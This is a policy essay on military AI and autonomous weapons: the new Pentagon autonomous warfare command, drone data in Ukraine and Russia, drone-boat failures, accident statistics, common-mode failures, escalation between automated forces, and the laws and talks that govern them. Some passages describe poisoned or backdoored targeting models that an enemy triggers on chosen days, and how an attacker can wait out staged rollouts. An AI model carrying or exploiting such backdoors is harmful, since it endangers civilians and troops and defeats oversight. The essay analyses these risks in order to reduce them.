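On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. The command will develop drones and other autonomous systems and distribute them across the forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the Pentagon last created a command of this kind in 2019, for space. Each service will add its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

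Project Agincourt, a year-long effort, will prepare for the new four-star command for autonomous warfare. Its leaders are the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. The project will put operators, engineers and companies into short development cycles and move decisions and money closer to the front. It will use realistic exercises, and combat where possible, to identify which systems deserve rapid expansion, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

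Combat has the great advantage of testing a system against a real enemy. Danzig argued in 2018 that a test range cannot reproduce everything an opponent will try. Engineers who talk to crews every week should also fix faults faster than those who read a report a year later. But combat is a poor place to discover that a recogniser confuses ambulances with troop carriers. Crews can rarely repeat a trial, and often nobody can visit the target to learn what was there.

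A command that develops a system, uses it and decides whether it worked also has a conflict of interest, because its officers have reasons to count doubtful strikes as successes. Congress made DOT&E independent of the services for much the same reason. DOT&E staff could check a sample of the claimed hits if they had the raw video and logs from Agincourt's trials, and sharing these would not slow the trials down.

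### Ukraine, Russia and China

Hegseth cited Ukraine as the model for rapid adaptation. By one estimate, drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, and both sides constantly change their radios, software and tactics to overcome new countermeasures. Ukraine also has a lot of real examples to learn from. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Ukrainian system OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022.

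Footage from the front can correct distribution shift, where field conditions differ from those in a model's training data. If an image-recognition model fails in the first snow, crews can send back snowy images within days. But the video that comes back is not a fair sample. Suppose a brigade launches 100 drones with new software, gets usable video of the outcome from 60, and finds that 54 of those worked. The success rate among those 60 is 90%, but the outcomes of the other 40 are unknown, so the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

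The missing videos are also likely to be the most important, because the jamming that leaves the onboard model in control may also cut the video.

Incentives also affect which results get reported. Ukraine gives its drone units points for hits confirmed on video, and they can exchange the points for more equipment. This quickly steers money toward drones that work, but it gives crews much less reason to send in video of a drone that hit an empty shed. If Ukraine also rewarded well-documented failures, the videos could both guide spending and give a fuller record of how the drones perform.

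Russia has a similar cycle. In 2024 its defence ministry set up a centre called Rubikon that brings together drone crews and developers. If investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, Russia has been testing self-targeting drones on a city. Defenders have covered tanks with plastic sheeting, but Russian developers can photograph the covered tanks and retrain the model, and the defenders can then change the covers.

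For Ukraine, waiting means more deaths, so it may be right to field software after a few days of trials. The case for the United States to copy that pace is strongest for systems that troops need in a current fight, and weaker for those that will not be used in combat for several years.

China's armed forces lack this stream of combat data. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study published by Georgetown's CSET, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence specialists. The specialists described problems with gathering and managing military data, weak testing and evaluation, and doubts about whether commanders could trust AI systems. American auditors and researchers have much the same worries about the Pentagon.

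In its 2021 position paper to a UN conference on weapons, China also asked states to keep weapon systems under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, and to keep AI data secure. A diplomatic paper shows what a government wants others to believe, so the journal articles, which specialists wrote for colleagues, are better evidence of real concern. However, researchers who want money for testing have a reason to stress how bad the testing is. Neither source shows how thoroughly the Chinese military tests a particular drone before fielding it.

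This evidence gives little support to the idea that China has gained speed by ignoring safety. It also does not prove that China is cautious, since the experts who are worried may not make the decisions. This uncertainty is a problem for American planners, because they cannot tell whether China is testing fully and the January strategy requires them to assume a race.

### Boats that did not stop

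Some recent American systems have failed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California in July, and another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but rescuers recovered him. According to Reuters, both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

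In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software had stopped responding properly during a Navy exercise that May. Stopping is usually a sensible response to a fault, but a boat that stops in a moving formation becomes an obstacle. The newspaper also reported that a Ukrainian security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril responded that failures are a normal part of developing and testing new weapons.

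The company has a point, because tests are meant to expose failures before they have serious consequences. A program that never loses a prototype is probably not testing hard enough. The boat accidents are more worrying because, according to published accounts, sailors were close to machines that behaved in ways they did not foresee and could not stop in time.

The reported causes of these accidents are mostly failures of software integration. The accidents don't show the effect of corrupted data, and it isn't clear that they show the effect of machine learning. They also happened too early to blame on the January 2026 strategy, and the cuts to DOT&E had barely begun. But they show what can go wrong when a military combines new products from several suppliers on a short schedule, which the Pentagon now plans to do far more often.

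### Have accident rates risen?

Nobody outside the military can say. A few dramatic failures in one year are not a rate, because a rate also requires a count of use:

reported accidents = uses × accidents per use × share of accidents reported

News stories usually give only the number of reported accidents, which doesn't show whether the accident rate rose or fell. Suppose the public hears of two accidents one year and six the next. If use grew from 1,000 missions to 10,000 and the military reported every accident, the rate fell from 0.2% to 0.06%. If use stayed the same, the rate tripled. If use stayed the same but the military became half as likely to report an accident, the rate rose sixfold.

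Even with perfect reporting, a small number of accidents makes it hard to tell whether the accident rate has changed. If there were two accidents in one year and five in the next, with the same amount of use in both, the rise could easily be luck. At an unchanged rate, each of the seven accidents would be equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance of five or more falling in the second would be 29/128, or about 23%. A real doubling in the rate of a rare accident might take several years of records to confirm, and by then most of the models would have changed.

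Accident records also depend on what militaries count as an accident. A unit may record a strike on the wrong truck as a success, whereas a collision between boats leaves damage that someone must explain. If militaries count only crashes and injuries to their own people, a target-recognition system could become much more dangerous to civilians while its accident record improves.

The best public figure on errors of this kind comes from a 2024 evaluation by the 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Much better software may have replaced that version since. War on the Rocks says no one inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications during the Iran campaign were correct. Classified files may show otherwise, but the Pentagon has published nothing that contradicts the claim.

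Public information about weapons testing has also become scarcer. By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics in Congress replied that the law requires an unclassified version.

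The official's concern is reasonable for some details. An enemy who learns that a recogniser fails in snow, or under a certain kind of netting, can exploit that the same week. The concern is much weaker for totals, because no one could learn how to defeat a particular drone from a yearly count of missions, accidents, confirmed wrong targets and software versions, grouped by broad type of system.

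The reports alone would not have answered the question, since most rapid programs and AI tools were never on DOT&E's list. But they gave outsiders some results from before the cuts to compare with later ones. Without that baseline, a rise or fall in reported accidents would be hard to interpret. In particular, an office with a third of its former civilian staff can be expected to document fewer faults even if the weapons have not improved.

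## How one failure can become a larger accident

An accident rate treats each accident as a separate event. That works well enough for crashes caused by worn parts, but copies of one model can all fail for the same reason on the same day. The damage then depends on how quickly people can stop them and whether an enemy's machines fire back before then.

### A thousand copies of one flaw

Suppose an army sends up 1,000 drones a day, each with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about ten drones fail on an average day, and between 4 and 17 fail on about 97 days in 100. The chance of 30 or more failing in a day is less than one in a million.

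Now give all 1,000 drones the same flaw, and let some condition trigger it on 1% of days. The average is still ten a day:

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

On most days no drone fails, but about once in 100 days they all do. This is a common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes many units fail together because they share a model or a data source. A commander who expects to lose ten drones can send ten extra, but spares don't help against a shared flaw because they have it too.

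Most fleets would have both kinds of failure. Let c be the chance that the shared flaw strikes on a given day, and q the chance that a drone otherwise fails on its own:

average share of drones that fail = c + (1 − c) × q

With c at 0.1% and q at 0.9%, the army still loses about ten drones a day on average, and its records will usually look ordinary. Over 200 days, though, the whole fleet has an 18% chance of failing on at least one day.

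Flying more drones in a trial does little to expose such a flaw, because flying 1,000 drones together tests that day's conditions only once. By the 3/n bound, testers would need about 300 days without a shared failure, in independent conditions, to put the chance of one below 1%.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a failure in ordinary software. Eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment were crossing the international date line when all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre's source is a retired general's remarks on television, not an accident report. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

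Drones with different software can still fail together if they use the same map, target database or pretrained model. A poisoned update is worse than an accidental flaw. The 1% figure no longer applies because the enemy controls when the failure is triggered, and would probably choose the day of its own attack.

One defence is to divide the fleet evenly between two models trained by different teams on different data. If each model has a 1% chance of a failure that affects every drone using it, and the two failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all 1,000 drones falls from 1% to 0.01%. However, the chance of losing at least half rises from 1% to about 2%, and the army must pay for two development programs and two sets of tests.

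Scharre argues that human operators naturally vary in the mistakes they make. Thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. This holds for misjudgments and lapses of attention, but less so when everyone follows the same bad order or consults the same corrupted database.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how small faults combine into large accidents. It concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

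His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes, and some of what they did in the meantime made things worse.

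Automatic safety devices worked at several points in that sequence without fixing either valve. Perrow argues more broadly that each new safeguard is also another part that can fail or interact with the rest. This could happen in a targeting system if engineers add a second model to check the first and both use a map that somebody has changed. The models' agreement may then make the officer more confident without making the result more reliable.

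In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear forces, which seemed to contradict it because they had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what he took for an intruder climbing the fence, actually a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

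The opposing school studies what it calls high-reliability organisations. Researchers at Berkeley spent time with aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. Both groups do dangerous work in crowded conditions with very few disasters. The researchers credited this record to backup systems, constant practice, a habit of reporting mistakes, and rules that let junior people act. On a carrier deck, even a low-ranking sailor who sees something wrong can halt landings. In software, according to Scharre, a labour-intensive process eventually reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's 500,000 lines of code to zero.

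The two schools can interpret the same event differently. One can take the officer on the Wisconsin runway as evidence that the organisation had enough slack to catch an error, and the other as evidence that it nearly launched nuclear weapons by mistake. The record of near misses doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how many similar errors would have gone uncaught.

For military AI, it is more useful to ask whether the conditions for high reliability exist. Carrier crews repeat the same operation many times a day and see at once whether it worked. A crew that flies interceptor drones every night against visible targets may come close to those conditions, but a targeting staff that receives a new model every month and seldom learns what its strikes hit does not. Larger programs also tend to contain more errors. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines for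 some rigorously tested software. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate it would contain about 2,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody could check every way they might combine.

Loosening the coupling is often easier than removing the complexity. Maven is complex however the military uses it, because it merges so many data sources. But a person who has an hour to question its output may catch a fault that could lead to a strike if the output went straight to a weapon.

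### Damage before people regain control

Scharre applies this to weapons by asking how much harm a failing system can do before someone stops it. He calls this its damage potential. It depends on the warhead and surroundings, the delay before people can correct the failure, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board and the distance the weapon can travel. For a shared flaw, it also depends on how many units are operating. A simple upper limit on wrong strikes is:

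number of units × the smaller of (shots carried per unit) and (firing rate × delay)

If 40 drones each carry six missiles and fire one every ten minutes, they may make 120 wrong strikes before people regain control after 30 minutes. If people cannot recall the drones, the total could reach 240.

Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars, two real and two hypothetical, to isolate the effect of autonomy. All four could use the same seeker and make the same mistake.

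| Weapon | How long it can search | Wrong targets before people can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile, fired at a chosen radar | about 4.5 minutes | one |
| Harpy, which searches an area on its own | more than 2.5 hours | one, but others already in the air may be impossible to recall |
| Drone that asks before each shot (hypothetical) | hours | one, if the operator notices |
| Drone that fires on its own (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | as many as it has missiles |

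The Harpy and the HARM can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy is more likely to encounter something it should not attack because it searches for much longer. The last drone carries more ammunition and may have a range of thousands of miles. Scharre notes that even without firing, a weapon that stops responding to commands can close an area to friendly forces, much as a minefield would.

He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but argues that it can still be less safe because each failure can be larger. Suppose the drone that asks first makes one wrong strike in 2% of missions, while the independent drone fires all six missiles at wrong targets in 0.1% of missions. The independent drone has the better average, with 0.006 wrong strikes per mission compared with 0.02. But if 40 independent drones share the flaw, they can all fail on the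 same day and make 240 wrong strikes, even with the same average.

CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, recommends that international talks focus on reducing inadvertent attacks rather than on human control itself (CNA, 2018). This is sensible where militaries can measure outcomes, since a person who approves every strike without checking it adds nothing to safety. The recommendation is harder to apply to a shared flaw that has never been triggered, because the outcomes so far will look excellent. In that case, a commander has to rely mostly on the limits on what the weapon could do.

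Armed forces also have a selfish reason to want such limits and keep a person in the chain. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* points out that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops faster than people could intervene. That incentive doesn't protect civilians where the military has no troops of its own.

### When two automated forces meet

A failure on one side can also trigger the other side's automated weapons. In a hypothetical case, two rival navies, A and B, have armed drone boats in the same strait. The model on one of A's boats misclassifies a flare as a missile launch, and the boat fires at the vessel that released it. B's shore battery, which is set to respond to attacks automatically, then destroys A's boat and a nearby radar.

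A's commanders now have a log that begins with a hostile launch and ends with a destroyed radar. The log is accurate except for the launch, which never happened. B's commanders know they launched no missile, so A's shot looks unprovoked to them. Each side has good reason to think the other started it, and neither can see the other's logs.

Even a weapon that identified every target correctly could cause a larger accident. Scharre describes a drone on patrol during a crisis that correctly identifies an enemy radar and attacks it when no one wanted to start a war. Commanders who send out such a drone with permission to fire have delegated to it something close to the decision to begin hostilities.

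Whether one shot leads to hundreds depends on how readily each side's systems respond. Suppose each attack by side A sets off an average of a attacks by side B, and each attack by B sets off an average of b attacks by A. Every full round of responses then multiplies the number of attacks by a × b. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the exchange dies out. If both are 1.2, the product is 1.44, and one attack becomes nearly 40 after ten rounds. At ten seconds a round, ten rounds take less than two minutes.

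A cannot learn from testing whether the exchange will grow, because that depends on b × a and B keeps its settings secret. But A can lower the product by itself. If both numbers start at 1.2 and A halves its own, the product falls to 0.72 and the exchange dies out, even if B changes nothing. However, A will then also respond more weakly to a real attack.

In 2018 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that cascading failures could lead automated systems into accidental battles (ITPro, *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*). According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and American scholars of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, adds that leaders might authorise a response before they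 understand what has happened. These are arguments about what could happen, and no public record shows two automated forces fighting in this way.

The nearest real event comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The two federal market regulators traced much of this "flash crash" to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when recent trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster still. This feedback loop did not require any program to malfunction. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the fall by placing large orders he meant to cancel, so false data may also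 have played a part.

An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades at absurd prices. The analogy fails here because two navies have no shared authority that can pause them both, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The crash shows that separately reasonable programs can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it provides very little evidence of how often weapons would do so.

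### Evidence from games and real incidents

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that studied escalation by putting people in charge of imaginary automated forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, to show resolve. This combination is worrying because a government that gives its machines more autonomy to show resolve also makes an accident harder to stop.

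But the game was exploratory, so it can show how machine speed might cause trouble, not how often it would, or whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* provides some evidence against the general fear that AI makes leaders more aggressive. Its researchers ran crisis games in early 2023 and randomly varied the level of AI capability, which had no observable effect on the strategies players chose. The games did not include accidents, though, so they don't test whether AI makes mistakes harder to contain. Simulations in which language models take the leaders' places are even harder to interpret because, as *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) argues, the source of their escalation is still unknown.

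In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players responded less forcefully when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. This matches what happened in June 2019, when Iran destroyed a large American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

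Losing a machine is different from a machine killing people. To learn how leaders would react to such deaths, experimenters could give officials the same fatal incident but vary whether the rival attributes it to a deliberate order, a human mistake or a software fault. They should also vary the number of simultaneous attacks.

Past cases are quite reassuring about single incidents. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. India took two days to explain publicly, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. That November a missile killed two people in Poland, a NATO member. Early reports blamed Russia, but by the next day Polish and NATO leaders were saying it had probably come from Ukrainian air defences. Iran did not go to war with the United States over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

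False data has also entered nuclear warning systems. In November 1979, information from a training exercise appeared on live American displays as a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

So states often absorb incidents, and anyone who predicts that one wrong shot will start a war should take this record seriously. The main exception also involved bad sensor readings. In August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack that almost certainly never happened, and the United States bombed North Vietnam the next day. Washington was already considering wider action there. An incident seems most dangerous when leaders are ready to believe the worst or want a reason to act.

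The incidents that states absorbed without escalating were also mostly isolated, and leaders had hours or days to investigate. Automation could remove both advantages. A single drone boat that fires by mistake looks like a malfunction, but if the same flaw makes 40 boats fire in the same minute, it looks like an ordered attack. A rival may then reject the true explanation as too convenient. The historical record is therefore much better evidence of how states would respond to one faulty weapon than to a fleet that shares a fault.

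### What could interrupt the chain

The simplest measures limit what a weapon can do even if every other safeguard fails. In the example of 40 drones, loading two missiles on each drone instead of six and flying only ten drones at a time reduces the worst case from 240 wrong strikes to 20. A smaller search area and a shorter flight also reduce how many wrong objects a drone can encounter. These limits reduce the harm even from flaws that nobody has discovered. They also make the weapon less useful against a large enemy force, so commanders will want to lift them in the battles where fratricide and civilian deaths are most likely.

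An army can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages, just as it can limit the damage from a faulty missile launcher by loading fewer missiles. It could install a new model on 50 of its 1,000 drones and fly each of them once a day for a week. If the update causes failures in 1% of missions and the failures are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 350 flights will reveal the problem. An enemy who has planted a backdoor in the model can avoid detection by waiting to trigger it until every drone has the update. The army can limit that risk by keeping the previous version on part of the fleet for longer, provided that version came from a source less likely to be corrupted.

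Every weapon also needs a fallback mode for when its link fails or its sensors disagree. If drones return home or cease fire when jammed, an enemy who knows this will jam them. A ship under missile attack also cannot stop defending itself. A reasonable compromise is to let machines keep shooting at incoming missiles but require a person to approve any strike on the ship or battery that launched them. Destroying a missile does not directly kill anyone on the other side, so the rival has less to retaliate for. In the model of two navies, this lowers a × b without leaving either ship defenceless.

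A military could also copy the exchanges' pause within its own forces. For example, after three attacks in a minute, each boat might call an operator and stop firing at anything except incoming missiles. In the example above, this would give the operator a chance to notice that three flares had been mistaken for missile launches. A could adopt such a pause without B's agreement.

Preventing encounters with uncrewed craft from going wrong requires agreement. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who convened a CNAS wargame, found that the existing rules for ships and aircraft suit uncrewed craft poorly, Breaking Defense reports. Some rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts. Others, including memoranda between the United States and China, explicitly cover only crewed craft. A captain who meets an uncrewed boat may therefore not know what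 it is supposed to do.

Leaders need a way to talk after an encounter has gone wrong. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would create a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching language from China's State Council, except that it refers to "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments also set up a wider dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November.

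This channel might not carry a call about a drone boat. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected it to handle civilian or cyber incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to alert each other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

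Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an account in Chinese state media, reports Xi as saying more generally that AI must always remain under human control. Even Bessent's version of the pledge does not clearly cover the drone boats, because an accidental shot in a strait is not a major operation unless someone responds to it.

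US and Chinese military officers have separate lines of contact. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed air and sea encounters in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made limited use of it. If one side suspends contact during a political crisis, the hotline may be unavailable when an accident is most dangerous.

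A phone call cannot stop an exchange that lasts two minutes, but it may prevent the next one if the caller can back up the explanation with action. For example, officials might initially think an attack was equally likely to have been accidental or deliberate. If a state that had an accident would always say so, and a deliberate attacker would make the same claim 80% of the time, hearing the claim raises the chance of an accident only from 50% to 56%. Grounding every drone of that type is more convincing because an attacker would lose the use of them. If every state that had an accident would do this, but only one in ten attackers would, the grounding raises the chance from 50% to 91%. It also keeps other drones with the same flaw out of the air while engineers look for it.

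## What the rules require of data, testing and human control

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. General law, Pentagon policy and a few political promises apply instead. Some of these would help more than others against corrupted data and hurried fielding. They differ in whether they are binding, whether they cover software that only recommends targets, whether they set requirements for training data, and whether anyone can check compliance.

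### Six instruments

The law of armed conflict governs every attack, whatever equipment the attacker uses. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that joined it to review new weapons for legality. Directive 3000.09 adds an approval procedure inside the Pentagon. Governments have also made each other two sets of promises about military AI in general: the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023, and the principles from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, part of the REAIM series. The HALO Act, the sixth instrument, is a US Senate bill.

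| Instrument | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | What does it ask of training data? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Yes, through the attack that follows | Nothing directly | Investigators and courts, afterwards |
| Article 36 review | Yes, for the Protocol's parties | Disputed | Nothing directly | The reviewing state |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only within the Pentagon | No | Data sources that staff can audit | Pentagon officials |
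| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes | Data sources that staff can audit | Each state, for itself |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | No | Yes | General principles on testing and risk | Each state, for itself |
| HALO Act, if enacted | Yes, for the Pentagon | In part | Data sources that staff can audit | The Pentagon, with reports to Congress |

At the A Coruña summit, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's principles, but the United States and China did not. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration, though not China or Russia. Its commitments on data go further than any treaty's. States that endorse it promise to train staff to guard against automation bias and to keep checking systems that continue learning after they enter service. But a government that breaks these promises faces no penalty, and no outside body has the right to check whether it is keeping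 them.

### A lawful attack on the wrong building

Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. Their decisions are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who made every feasible check and then struck a school, because all her sources still listed it as a barracks, may have killed children without breaking the law. Her sources could be wrong because someone poisoned the data or because nobody kept the database up to date.

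What counts as feasible can change, though. An officer who could have opened last week's satellite image and didn't has a weaker defence than one who had no image. A military that has tested its staff with planted errors, and found that they catch one wrong target in ten, could hardly keep treating their approval as adequate verification. The duty to verify becomes more demanding as a military learns more about its own failures, and this gives it a reason not to measure them.

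### Weapons reviews

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers typically receive a description of the weapon, its test results and its intended use, and they can approve it with conditions, such as a ban on use in cities. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told government experts in March that these reviews are already a legal obligation, not just good practice. That is true for the Protocol's parties, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined. The Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy, and no rule requires any state to publish its findings.

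An Article 36 review done in good faith could still approve a model with a backdoor. Singapore's delegate, citing the ICRC's commentaries, said at talks in Geneva that reviewers assess a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). That use doesn't include an enemy triggering the backdoor. Lawyers can narrow this gap by asking where the starting model came from and what a red team found when it attacked the system, but Article 36 doesn't require them to ask.

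It is also unclear when a retrained model needs a new review. A draft from the same talks, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have called for one after any change with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The size of a software update does not show how large that impact is. Lawyers could instead require a new review whenever the old and new versions give different results on more than, say, 0.5% of test pictures.

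### Approval inside the Pentagon

Directive 3000.09 requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials review the weapon again. They must confirm, among other things, that it lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that it stops or prompts its operators for instructions if it can't finish an engagement within the set time and area, and that it has performed reliably in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

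Under the directive, an earlier approval does not cover a new variant if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially. This rule suits learned systems better than Article 36 because it explicitly covers changes to the algorithm, which can happen while the hardware stays the same. The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, but it doesn't specify what they should look for, and records of origin alone would not expose a false label.

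Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks do not need senior review. A program manager who wants to field a swarm quickly therefore has a reason to argue that it is semi-autonomous because, even when hunting for scattered tanks, it is still attacking a "specific target group". The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. Because the directive is policy rather than law, the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive more of it.

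The defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive to Congress within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Neither act sets a standard that a weapon must meet.

### The HALO Act

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would put much of the directive into a law that no Pentagon board could waive. He introduced the bill on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

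The bill's most useful clause may be its requirement that every covered system undergo realistic operational tests "regardless of the acquisition pathway". Many faster programs now avoid the test office, DOT&E, and this clause would stop them from doing so. The bill would also require records of target data and operator actions detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct a strike. Operators would get live information about the quality of the data a system is using. An armed drone that lost its radio link could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. A weapon like the one investigators described in Zaporizhzhia might not meet that rule.

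It is unclear whether the bill covers decision-support systems. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to prioritise or recommend targets, so much depends on whether Maven is a "weapon system". Its users can order a strike from the same screen that shows the target, which is a good argument that it is. But the bill exempts two groups from most of its requirements: systems that aren't weapons, and systems whose only purpose and outcome is to identify targets. Those that only identify targets would still have to undergo testing. Semi-autonomous weapons would again not need the senior review.

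The bill's requirements are also weaker for people than for machines. Tests "may include" a check that operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would legally require something like the planted-error exercise. The bill does not explicitly mention training data, although auditors could reasonably read "data sources" to include it.

DOT&E would have to set the standards, approve test plans and keep a central record of failures. That record could provide the accident counts that outsiders lack, but the office lost most of its authorised civilian posts in 2025. Another clause needs redrafting because it requires the Pentagon to stop using any system it cannot certify, but also requires a justification of that system's "continued use".

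### Two words change places in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and landmines. A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years drafting elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. They adopted their report by consensus on 5 September 2026.

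The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and to make sure a weapon could not significantly change its own mission by learning in real time. They were also to prevent bias in data sets and automation bias as far as possible. Before the final session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the detail on human control, along with requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

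During the last week, the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgement". "Human" had applied to both nouns, but under the new wording control might come from software or from a limit built into the weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate supported the change, saying the old wording encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while a weapon operates. The British delegate also supported it, arguing that human control is only one of the kinds a military may need. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human.

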